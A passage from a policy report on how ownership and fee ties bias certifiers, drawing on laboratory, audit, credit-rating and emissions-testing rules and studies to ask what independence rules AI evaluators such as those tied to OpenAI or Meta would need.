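| TÜV Rheinland PTL | A part-owner took stakes in companies that used its technology | Annual reports on those stakes, and no testing for companies in which the part-owner held over 2 per cent |

OSHA's decisions depended on whether it could check compliance. Intertek's affiliate made one type of product, so a ban on testing it was easy to enforce. Emerson made so many products, and bought and sold companies so often, that OSHA did not believe anyone could keep track. Wendel's holdings posed the same problem until Curtis-Straus offered to pay the monitor.

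OSHA first raised the problem in April 2007 but did not decide the case until seven years later, and Curtis-Straus kept its recognition throughout. The 2 per cent threshold therefore did little to protect anyone who relied on the laboratory's certificates in the meantime.

OSHA has since changed its approach. Jillings (2019), in *Directive Transition Memo*, told laboratories that a revised policy would focus on how well they identify, eliminate and control risks to their impartiality. A 2016 draft of that policy, OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines*, required controls that would keep the confidence of a "reasonable person", much like the accountants' test of independence in appearance. This is more flexible than a percentage, but the laboratory that has a tie is the first to judge it. The draft also required certifiers to deal with failed products without helping to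 redesign them. AIUC, which helps developers fix an agent and then tests it again, might have trouble meeting that requirement.

It is unclear whether the monitor is still in place. OSHA's *Bureau Veritas Consumer Products Services, Inc* (2021), which renewed the same laboratory's recognition, cites the 2000 terms and "all previously published conditions" on the laboratory's scope, but does not mention monitoring.

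### What the international standards allow

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 divides inspection bodies into types A, B and C by their independence. A type A body must be independent of the companies that design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. A type B body is a separate part of such a company and inspects only for that company. A type C body may also belong to such a company but sells inspections to others, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item. Boeing's delegated employees would come closest to type B, although airlines and passengers relied on their decisions.

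The standard allows a type A body to share owners with companies it must be independent from if the owners cannot influence the result of an inspection, for example in a cooperative with many members. Insurers are not on the standard's list of such companies, so an insurer can own a type A body.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, a certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain what it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients. The ban also covers the rest of its legal entity and any company it controls, but it does not apply in full to a parent or sister company. If one of these makes the product or advises the client, the certifier must ensure the relationship does not compromise its impartiality, and nobody who works for that company may take part in the certifier's management, reviews or decisions.

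The direction of ownership therefore matters a great deal. If Northgate owned Tern, it could not certify Tern's AI agent. If a holding company owned both, Northgate could certify the agent with separate staff. Separate staff would reduce the self-review threat, but the holding company would still profit from a pass, and Northgate would have to show that it had this self-interest under control.

### How the testing groups separate advice from certification

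The Swiss group SGS and its competitor Intertek sell testing, certification, training and advice around the world. ISO/IEC 17065 allows this because its ban on consultancy applies client by client, so a group can advise one manufacturer and certify another. Such a group usually keeps certification in units with their own accreditation and decision-makers, and checks for earlier advisory work before it accepts a client. Someone who has advised a client must wait, commonly two years, before taking part in a decision about the same product. The standard also forbids certifiers from suggesting that certification will be cheaper or easier for clients who hire a particular consultant.

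UL Solutions, which has a software and advisory division, says it cannot consult for manufacturers whose medical devices it certifies under EU rules. Regulators have paid less attention to certifiers' advisory work in other areas. Curtis-Straus asked OSHA what concerns it had raised when UL bought Springboard Engineering, which advised companies on making products more reliable. OSHA replied that it had imposed no independence conditions on UL or SGS and did not see the relevance.

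These groups' size gives them some protection from pressure by clients. UL Solutions had revenue of nearly $3.1 billion in 2025 and more than 80,000 customers, an average of less than $39,000 each, so losing almost any one of them would do it little financial harm.

A common owner's business ties are also harder to track when the company is large. UL Solutions began selling AI safety certification in 2025, and in November 2026 it agreed to buy Worldly, whose software tracks the supply chains of more than 300 brands. Some of those brands may also need UL certificates, so UL Solutions will have to check for conflicts again once the purchase is complete.

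## What may the owners of auditors and credit raters not do?

Financial regulators have written far more detailed ownership rules than OSHA has for laboratories. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, sets the conditions for auditing them in Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X. The rule's general test resembles the accountants' test of independence in appearance. An auditor fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The rule also lists specific ties that disqualify an auditor even if its work is honest.

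### What may an auditor own?

The strictest limit is on direct financial interests in the company under audit, such as shares, bonds or options. Under the rule's current text, in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accounting firm may not have any such interest. The ban also covers the audit team, its supervisors, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all these people. Partners and professional staff elsewhere in the firm may own up to 5 per cent of the client's shares. An AI evaluator with the same rule would have to keep anyone who owns shares in a developer away from its tests of that developer, which would be hard because many experts in the field own such shares.

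An indirect interest disqualifies the auditor only if it is material, meaning large enough to matter to its holder. Owning up to 5 per cent of a diversified fund doesn't count as material. But an investment through a fund counts as direct if the auditor helps choose the fund's investments, or if the fund is undiversified and has at least 20 per cent of its money in the client.

The rule also bars a client from owning any shares in its auditor, and bars the client's directors and officers from owning more than 5 per cent.

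An auditor also may not charge a fee that depends on what it finds, or sell a client any product for a commission. An audit firm therefore probably could not copy AIUC's plan to certify developers and take a share of the profit on the insurance it sells them.

### Which related companies count?

These limits would be easy to avoid if they applied only to the two companies that signed the audit contract. The SEC therefore defines both sides broadly. The "accounting firm" includes its parents, subsidiaries and associated entities, and the "audit client" includes these affiliates:

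- any company that controls the client or that the client controls;
- a company with significant influence over the client, which accountants usually presume at 20 per cent of the votes, unless the client is immaterial to that company;
- a company over which the client has significant influence, unless that company is immaterial to the client;
- a sister company under the same control, if it and the client are both material to the company that controls them.

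The condition on sister companies dates from 2020. Before then, every sister company counted, however small, according to the Federal Register's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020). The law firm Stradley Ronon (2020) notes that the narrower test also applies to portfolio companies, the businesses an investment fund owns.

Suppose a fund controls a listed company through a stake worth $700 million and also owns a software maker worth $5 million. Before 2020, the listed company's auditor could not keep the software maker's books. Now it can, unless the software maker is material to the fund.

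This spares auditors from losing a client over a tie that is trivial to the fund, but the same tie may be important to the auditor. If the software maker pays the auditor $1 million a year for bookkeeping, the fund's managers can reward or punish the auditor of their much larger company by continuing or ending that contract. Only the rule's general test would cover this. The definition of the accounting firm has no such exemption, so an auditor's parent counts as part of the firm whatever its size.

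### Enron and the limits on consulting

Rules on shareholding would not have prevented the best-known audit failure. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a conflict of interest because of the fees it earned from Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships whose accounts it then audited. That advice created a self-review threat in addition to the self-interest threat from the fees.

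In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but according to notes of the meeting, its fees might reach $100 million a year.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. A cap on the share of revenue from any one client, like the 10 or 15 per cent that Brundage and colleagues discuss for AI auditors, would therefore have had no effect. But the partner in Houston who led the audit had much more to lose than the firm, because Enron was his main client.

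Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC wrote the Act's limits into Rule 2-01. The rule bars auditors from providing ten kinds of service to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial software, valuing assets, internal auditing and legal work. Auditors may still give most tax advice, but the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve this and any other permitted services in advance. The audit firm may not pay its audit partners for selling them.

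A lead partner must leave an audit after five years and stay away for another five. Other senior partners on the audit must leave after seven years and stay away for two. Rotation limits personal loyalty, but the new partner works for the same firm and has the same commercial reason to keep the client.

A member of the audit team must also wait a year before taking a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, such as finance chief. This cooling-off period is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer. Someone who leaves a client for its auditor has no fixed wait, but must stay out of audits of the period when they worked at the client. Many AI evaluators recruit from developers, so moves from developer to evaluator may be more common than the reverse.

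### Private equity buys into accounting

Among owners of accounting firms, the closest counterpart to a venture fund that backs both Northgate and Calder is a private equity fund, which buys businesses to sell them later at a profit. A private equity fund cannot buy an audit firm outright, because certified accountants must own at least a majority of any firm that does audits and similar work (O'Bannon 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*).

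The usual solution, which accountants call an alternative practice structure, is to split the firm in two. A partnership owned by accountants keeps the licence and signs the audits. A separate company, owned by the fund and the firm's partners, takes over the tax and consulting business and employs most of the staff. The partnership pays the company for staff, offices and software. EisnerAmper adopted this structure in 2021 with money from TowerBrook, and Grant Thornton's US firm did so in 2024 with New Mountain Capital.

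The fund has no vote in the partnership and cannot sign or refuse an audit opinion. But the company it partly owns decides how much to spend on the people and tools that the auditors use. Audit partners who own shares in the company also gain if the fund sells its stake at a high price, which may happen within a few years. For example, New Mountain Capital invested in the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman in 2021 and agreed in January 2025 to sell its stake to Blackstone.

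Now suppose that an invented fund, Harrow, owns 45 per cent of Finch Advisory, the investor-owned half of an accounting firm, and also invests in Dunmore, a listed company worth $1.2 billion. The firm's other half, Finch LLP, audits Dunmore for $2 million a year. Finch LLP pays $1.5 million of this to Finch Advisory, which makes a $300,000 profit on it. Harrow's share of that profit is $135,000. If the auditors forced Dunmore to correct its accounts, Dunmore's shares would fall by 10 per cent.

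| Harrow's stake in Dunmore | Harrow's loss if the shares fall | Is Finch LLP independent under Rule 2-01? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $72 million | No. Harrow controls Dunmore, so it counts as the client, and a client may not invest in its auditor |
| 25% | $30 million | No. Harrow is a shareholder in the firm with more than 5% of the client, and probably has significant influence over it |
| 8% | $9.6 million | Probably not, because of the same 5% limit |
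| 4% | $4.8 million | Unclear. Only the general test applies, unless Harrow controls Finch Advisory |

The answers assume that Finch Advisory is an associated entity of Finch LLP, and so part of the accounting firm. If it were not, Harrow would own no part of the auditor and most of the bans would not apply. If Harrow bought control of Finch Advisory, it would probably count as the auditor's parent and could not own any shares in Dunmore.

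The 4 per cent stake is the most worrying case, because Harrow could lose about 36 times its annual earnings from the audit without breaking any specific limit. Finch LLP might not know about the stake. To find out, it would have to track everything Harrow buys, a task OSHA thought impossible for Emerson's laboratory.

### What are the rule-makers changing?

Nobody had adopted a full set of rules for these deals by early December 2026. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, has gone furthest. Its ethics committee circulated a discussion paper in 2025, and the AICPA followed with a draft that December. Winston & Strawn's *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments* explains that the existing guidance dates from 2000, when the buyers were listed companies.

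The draft would treat the audit partnership and its investor-owned sister as firms in one network, with identical independence requirements. In the example, Finch Advisory could not own shares in Dunmore or sell it any service forbidden to Finch LLP. But the draft would also narrow the definition of a network, which had automatically included companies under common control. Without this change, a fund's 60 other companies could all belong to the network, and any one of them could disqualify the auditor, for example by keeping an audit client's books. With the change, the fund and those companies would escape the requirements unless somebody wrote separate rules for them.

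The draft drew at least 81 comment letters, according to the AICPA's *Comment letters*. They came from large audit firms, Citrin Cooperman, state regulators and IESBA, the international ethics board. NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, also replied in its *Response to PEEC Proposed Revisions Related to Alternative Practice Structures* (2026). The comments led the committee to reconsider, and in August 2026 it discussed banning audit clients from investing in the firms that audit them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. The SEC already has such a ban, but the AICPA's code also covers audits of private companies, which are most of the businesses that a private equity fund owns. The AICPA released revised guidance for comment on 3 November.

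IESBA's code treats firms as a network if they cooperate and share profits, ownership, control or management. Each firm in a network must be independent of the others' audit clients. Finch LLP and Finch Advisory would almost certainly count as a network, but it is less clear whether Harrow would be part of it.

The SEC has not proposed a rule, and its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has denied reports that it plans to relax its existing auditor independence rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* reports that his staff are reviewing those rules because private equity is investing in audit firms and because auditors and their clients are adopting AI. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*, Hohl said the staff would first update their published answers to common questions, then work with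 the US audit regulator to align the two bodies' rules, and after that possibly revise the SEC's own rules.

Critics are suspicious of the review, which The Dig's *Auditor independence* calls the "latest push to relax the rules, again" in its headline. According to an interview it quotes, some smaller accounting firms stop auditing listed companies after private equity buys them, because that market is too expensive to work in. Independence rules are only part of that expense, but a strict ownership rule can still reduce the number of auditors as well as the number of conflicts, and frontier AI already has few specialists.

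### The EU's limits for credit raters

The European Union sets numerical limits on the stakes that investors may hold in credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. It first regulated the agencies through Regulation 1060/2009, after they had given high ratings to mortgage securities that then failed. Regulation 462/2013 amended that law to cover the agencies' shareholders.

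| Tie | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The agency itself owns any shares or debt of the company it rates | It may not issue a new rating |
| A shareholder has at least 5% of the agency and at least 5% of the rated company | The agency may rate the company but must disclose the tie |
| A shareholder has at least 10% of both | The agency may not issue a new rating |
| The rated company has at least 10% of the agency | The agency may not issue a new rating |
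| A shareholder has at least 5% of one agency | It may not own 5% or more of another, sit on its board or control it |

If one of the forbidden ties arises after the agency has issued a rating, the agency must disclose the tie immediately and consider whether to change or withdraw the rating. The agency must also disclose when someone who owns at least 5 per cent of it is a director of the rated company. If that person owns at least 10 per cent, the agency may not issue a new rating.

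Both capital and votes count towards the thresholds. This closes a gap that double voting rights, like those at Bureau Veritas, would otherwise open.

The limit on owning two agencies protects the value of a second opinion. If an issuer shopped for ratings, a shareholder with large stakes in two agencies would earn money whichever agency the issuer chose. Investors who buy ratings from two agencies as a cross-check would also rely on firms with a common owner. The limit does not apply to agencies in the same group, which are openly one business, or to most holdings through diversified funds. The exemption for funds is large, since Vanguard's funds together own more than 5 per cent of both Moody's and S&P Global.

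Under these rules, the fund that owns 15 per cent of Northgate and 6 per cent of Calder would have to disclose the tie to Northgate's readers, but Northgate could keep certifying Calder. If the fund raised its stake in Calder to 10 per cent, Northgate would have to stop certifying Calder. Northgate's own 3 per cent stake in Calder would disqualify Northgate at once.

The European regulator, ESMA, has enforced the limits. In 2019 it fined three Fitch companies about €5.1 million in a case concerning a large indirect shareholder who sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated. In 2021 it fined five Moody's companies €3.7 million for similar failures involving Moody's shareholders. ESMA needed only the lists of shareholders and directors, not proof that any rating was too high.

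### Why use a number instead of a test of control?

A rule that applied only to controlling owners would miss all of these cases. An investor's gain from a favourable verdict grows in proportion to its stake, with no jump at 50 per cent. Berkshire Hathaway has never controlled Moody's, but a study found that the agency favoured companies in which its large shareholders had invested.

Control is also hard to establish because it can depend on board seats, private agreements between shareholders, or how many of the other owners vote. Curtis-Straus and OSHA spent years arguing about what Wendel could make the laboratory do. By contrast, an investor can look up a 10 per cent limit before it buys, and an outsider can often check compliance afterwards from public filings.

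But a percentage stake is a poor measure of temptation. A 4 per cent stake in a developer worth $20 billion is worth $800 million, while 10 per cent of a $10 million start-up is worth only $1 million. The EU rule restricts only the second investor. Investors can also avoid the rule by stopping at 4.9 per cent, or by buying separately and acting together. The SEC's materiality test comes closer to measuring the money at stake, but the auditor is usually the first to judge what is material.

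The EU rule partly addresses this by also covering shareholders below the thresholds if they can exercise significant influence over the agency in another way. AI developers have very high valuations, so adding a dollar limit to the percentage limit would catch more of the stakes that matter.

### Do ownership rules matter if the client still pays?

The main reason to doubt that these rules are enough comes from *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), in which the psychologist Don Moore and three colleagues argue that auditors seldom decide to be corrupt. An auditor who wants to keep a client reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing, accepts a small misstatement one year, and then finds it harder to object to a larger one the next. They call this "moral seduction". Its main cause is that clients pay their auditors, and rules that forbid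 particular shareholdings or services don't change that. They say the rules go no further because accounting firms lobby hard and constantly, while the public takes notice only after a scandal.

The Enron case supports them. Andersen's conflict did not come from owning Enron shares, and a complete ban on consulting would still have left it with $25 million a year in audit fees to protect. Sarbanes–Oxley moved the power to hire and dismiss auditors from a company's managers to its board's audit committee. That helps when managers are deceiving their own directors, but less when flattering accounts benefit existing shareholders at the expense of lenders and future investors, because the directors represent the shareholders.

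Ownership is a separate conflict, which would remain even if a regulator paid the auditor. Moore's account of bias also makes formal rules more useful. If auditors cannot notice their own bias, neither good intentions nor an inspector's questions will reveal it, so a regulator has to act on things it can see, such as shares, fees and jobs. Moore proposed rules of this kind in 2002 with Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein. Under their proposal, auditors would sell no other services, take no jobs with clients, and serve fixed terms during which the client could not dismiss them.

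The objection is therefore strongest against a regulator that only bans shareholdings. EU law goes a little further by requiring most listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, although governments may allow longer, so no auditor can expect to keep a client forever. The limit for credit ratings is four years, but it covers only re-securitisations, the repackaged debts that did some of the worst damage in 2008.

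## How large is the bias where it has been measured?

The American and European ownership rules assume that an owner's shares can influence a certifier's verdict. To test this, researchers must work out what verdict a certifier without the ownership tie would have reached. This is easiest in credit rating, because two agencies usually rate the same bond. Researchers who study factories and cars have instead repeated the certifier's test or compared very large numbers of similar cases.

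### Moody's and its shareholders

Moody's was a division of the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate listed company. Over the next ten years, two investors, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 per cent of it. In *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017) examined whether Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which these two had important investments. They compared Moody's rating of each bond with the rating from its rival S&P. Anything that makes a bond safer should raise both ratings, so its effect on the difference between them should mostly cancel out.

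The working paper *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015) covers 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies. The two investors had important stakes in the issuers of 927 of these bonds. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated those 927 bonds 0.467 notches higher than other bonds, after allowing for the issuer's size, debts and profits. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A2 to A1, so the effect is about one extra step for every two bonds. Each extra notch from Moody's went with an interest rate 0.26 percentage points lower. For a bond of average size, $325 million, the higher rating was therefore worth about $400,000 a year.

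The details are consistent with ownership causing the gap. The gap was wider for companies in which the two investors held larger stakes, and reached 0.73 notches for the top tenth. It was also wider for Berkshire's companies than for those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's. Investors who had held a large stake in Moody's for less than three years got no detectable benefit. When both agencies eventually made the same downgrade to one of Berkshire's or Davis's companies, Moody's was about 71 days slower than S&P.

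Moody's had not favoured the same companies before 2000, while Berkshire and Davis had no stake in it, which counts against the explanation that Buffett simply picks safe companies and Moody's recognises them. Kedia and colleagues also tested whether Moody's knew more about these companies than S&P did. They found that its higher ratings did not go with a lower estimated risk of default, and that its rating changes did not move the price of insurance against default by more than usual, as both should have if it knew more. They did not find evidence that either investor asked for anything, and suggest that analysts could have learned of the holdings from public filings or from the companies themselves. Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares has "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions".

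Other studies estimate different effect sizes. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compares Berkshire's companies with a weighted combination of other companies whose earlier ratings match theirs. It estimates that the ratings of Berkshire's companies were inflated by nearly two notches by 2005, after which the inflation faded. Jiang (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model*, argues that looking at one or two owners is misleading, because 90 per cent of the bonds that Moody's rated came from companies in which some Moody's shareholder had invested. A comparison based on Berkshire may therefore count favours that Moody's did for other owners as favours to Berkshire.

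Jiang tracked more than 1,500 shareholders and found effects that ranged from nothing to 31 per cent, with little favouritism towards risky bonds. Favourable treatment fell among the most closely connected tenth of issuers, where Berkshire's companies are concentrated. This seems to conflict with the finding that Berkshire's companies gained most, though Jiang suggests that public concern about Buffett's stake may have made Moody's careful. Most of this evidence points to favouritism, but the estimated size depends heavily on which companies the researcher treats as unconnected.

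### What changed when Moody's went public?

Moody's also became more lenient toward companies in general. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared Moody's ratings with S&P's before and after Moody's went public. According to the 2013 draft, Moody's was on average 0.30 notches stricter than S&P on 5,722 bonds issued from 1995 to 1999. It was 0.29 notches more lenient on 2,783 bonds issued from 2001 to 2005, a shift of 0.59 notches. S&P's ratings showed no sign of becoming stricter.

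Moody's gave its most generous ratings to companies that issued many bonds and to those that also issued structured products, complex securities that earned agencies high fees. This looks like the client-pays problem, made worse by shareholders who wanted revenue to grow. A certifier's owners can therefore weaken its standards even if they have no stake in its clients.

The study's weakness is that it covers one company and one event. It acknowledges that something else may have changed at Moody's around 2000. It tests one alternative explanation, the expansion of the third agency, Fitch, and finds that Moody's loosened its ratings even in industries where competition from Fitch changed least. The general loosening also complicates the shareholder study, since part of the improvement in ratings of Berkshire's companies after 2000 may have had nothing to do with Berkshire. The comparison with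 other companies in the same years is less affected.

### Ratings that no default can correct

ESG ratings grade a company's environmental, social and governance record. They resemble AI certificates more closely than bond ratings do, because no event like a default shows that a rating was wrong. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) found that companies tended to get higher ratings when they shared a major shareholder with the agency rating them. When a change in an agency's ownership created such a tie, the agency later upgraded the company, while other agencies left their ratings unchanged. The evidence is stronger because the change happened at the agency and not at the company.

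Some of the increase came from information passed through the common owner, mostly about immaterial matters. Companies that began with inflated ratings later had worse ESG records. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, the study covers a single agency, KLD, over a fairly short period, and the researchers do not claim to have settled how the owners' influence works.

A certifier may also favour its parent's customers. Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater in 2019. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but companies pay for their own credit ratings, so the purchases gave the ESG raters a new reason to please those companies. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, compared more than 25,000 ratings, using three other ESG raters as the benchmark. After the purchases, the ratings of the parents' existing clients rose by about 17 per cent of a standard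 deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. The rise was larger for clients that bought more credit ratings. Before the purchases, there was no meaningful gap between clients and other companies, according to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova.

This study is the closest anyone has come to measuring what might happen at Northgate if its parent also sold Calder insurance. The shift was modest, and the ratings also became worse at predicting later ESG news. But the study covers only two purchases, and it cannot show whether the raters changed their methods or used their discretion within the existing ones.

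### Garages that test cars

Many American states let private garages test vehicle emissions. The driver pays the garage and wants to pass, but other people breathe the extra pollution if the garage cheats. In *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, Pierce and Toffel (2013) used millions of tests from one state and found that garages are less lenient when they offer certain combinations of services or have certain forms of governance.

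Their explanation is that other business can make a garage either more lenient or stricter. A garage that hopes a driver will come back for repairs has a reason to pass the car. But a garage with a valuable name or a large business that a government penalty would disrupt has more to lose if inspectors catch it cheating. Standard procedures and checks by a head office can also restrain its staff. The study's main weakness is that garages choose their own lines of business, so honest owners may simply prefer certain kinds. The study also concerns a firm's own side business, not shares in the firm it judges.

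The economist Thomas Hubbard found that California inspectors at garages that both test and repair cars tended to help cars pass, even though each failure could bring in a repair. A returning customer was apparently worth more than one repair. It is therefore risky to predict the direction of a certifier's bias from a single source of income, such as the insurance premiums that a group earns from systems that pass.

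Competition adds to the pressure on inspectors to pass cars. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) reports that competing inspectors in Chile had a reason to misreport, and that giving each market to a single inspector cut emissions substantially and permanently. Both results fit the model in which two rating agencies can serve the market worse than one.

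### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change this arrangement for two years at 233 plants picked at random from 473. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

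At the 233 plants, the researchers made these changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to back-check a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. The visits were unannounced and typically came within a couple of weeks.
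4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits reported that a plant met a pollution limit when the back-check showed that it did not. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new arrangement cut false reports by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent of audits. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

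Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully about the plants the researchers had assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Gujarat already had several safeguards that seemed strong. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules achieved little because the board assumed the reports were unreliable and barely used them. Rotating auditors may do more where someone checks their work.

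The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth a year later at the same plants. The higher fee may explain part of the improvement. The old fee was often less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors had probably been inventing readings without visiting the chimney. But with a higher fee alone, an auditor could have kept the extra money and still reported what the plant wanted. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another, and they have some non-randomized evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right.

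The experiment also did not test ownership conflicts, which remain even when auditors are paid centrally. A back-check could still expose a false reading, whatever the auditor's motive.

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is much cheaper than back-checks, but it can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each student got advice from another participant who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

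Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the students did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Students who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough. They guessed about $18, compared with about $17 for students who did not know, and they earned less. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead someone who knew about their incentive.

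The same researchers got similar results in later experiments, but the advisers in them had no reputation to protect and could not avoid the conflict. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decline the conflict, having to disclose it led most of them to decline. Disclosure may therefore work better on an evaluator that can sell its shares in a developer than on one that cannot leave its parent company.

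The Moody's study provides some evidence from a real market that professional investors with money at risk apparently made no allowance for Berkshire's ties to companies that Moody's rated. Berkshire's holdings were public, yet a higher rating from Moody's lowered the interest rate on those companies' bonds by about as much as it did for other companies.

Publishing the evidence behind a rating may reduce bias more than disclosing the conflict of interest. Li and colleagues found that ESG ratings were less inflated for companies that published more about their ESG records, possibly because outsiders could more easily notice an undeserved rating. They did not test disclosure of the conflict itself, so their study does not show which works better.

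### Has anyone measured this in AI?

No published study appears to compare AI evaluators that have ties to a developer with evaluators that have none. The Moody's method could work if two evaluators, only one with a tie, judged the same version of a system against the same standard. A researcher would need every verdict, published or not, along with the raw results and a record of what each evaluator could access. The researcher would also need the size of each tie in dollars and its start and end dates, because a change in ownership gives the clearest comparison.

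The small number of verdicts is a serious obstacle to measuring this bias among AI evaluators. Suppose evaluators without ties pass 70 per cent of systems and those with ties pass 80 per cent of similar ones. A researcher would need about 290 verdicts from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap in false passes as large as the one in Gujarat would take only about 40 verdicts from each group, but someone would have to repeat every test to find out which passes were false. Frontier developers release too few models for the larger study, though certifiers of AI agents might eventually issue enough certificates.

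Repeating a test is also harder with an AI system than with a chimney. If 5 per cent of attacks on an agent succeed and two honest evaluators each try 100 attacks, their counts of successful attacks will differ by three or more about 40 per cent of the time. The developer may also have changed the agent before the second test. A single disagreement would therefore be weak evidence of bias, and a researcher would have to look for a pattern across many systems.

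Waiting for accidents would be even less useful. Kedia and colleagues could not use defaults to judge Moody's ratings because none of the new bonds from Berkshire's and Davis's companies defaulted within two years. Their case relies on the second agency's opinion, even though credit ratings are supposed to be easy to check because bonds eventually default or pay. Severe AI harms are also rare, so a study of AI evaluators would depend on second opinions at least as much.

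Researchers can also look for bias by recalculating a certifier's verdicts from its own rules. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for about 16,000 companies a year. The researchers found that committees at MSCI, the largest ESG rater, often adjusted scores in ways that kept companies in the same grade. MSCI replied that the researchers had not fully reproduced its scoring, partly because its parameters can change during the year. The study did not examine ownership, but the same method could show whether an AI evaluator's final verdicts on its owner's companies are more favorable than its raw scores justify. To avoid a similar dispute, the evaluator would have to publish its exact scoring rules and the pass mark for each test.

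The direction of the bias is more likely to carry over to AI than its size. An effect of half a notch would leave most pass-or-fail decisions unchanged and matter mainly for systems close to the pass mark. Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether 173 of the bonds were investment grade, the line below which many institutions may not buy. Moody's gave the higher rating to all four of these that came from Berkshire's or Davis's companies, but four bonds are too few to prove much. The bias may be larger for AI. Rating agencies had decades of experience with corporate bonds, and Kedia and colleagues expect more bias for complicated securities that only one agency rates. An AI system that a single evaluator has tested by its own methods is more like those securities than like an ordinary bond.

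## Which AI evaluators have ties to the developers they test?

A study of bias among AI evaluators would have to start with a list of their ties to developers. Companies have announced enough purchases, investments and appointments to begin that list. Looser ties, such as a tester discussing a job with a developer or a donor owning shares in one, are harder to find. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from evaluators' disclosures and critics' research.

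### Testers that developers own

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. The purchase had not yet closed when OpenAI announced it.

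Promptfoo's customers can run its tests themselves and read the results, so OpenAI could not quietly turn a fail into a pass. But as Promptfoo's owner, OpenAI decides which attacks the tool includes. A bank that used Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic one would be relying on tests chosen by one of the two competitors. If the bank built its agent on OpenAI's Frontier, OpenAI would supply both the agent and the test, which is a self-review threat. The open-source code is a partial safeguard because outsiders can read the tests and add their own. There is no sign that OpenAI has weakened any of the tests.

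Meta has a large stake in Scale AI, which ranks Meta's models. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale mainly sells training data to developers, but it also publishes rankings of AI models, based partly on questions it keeps private.

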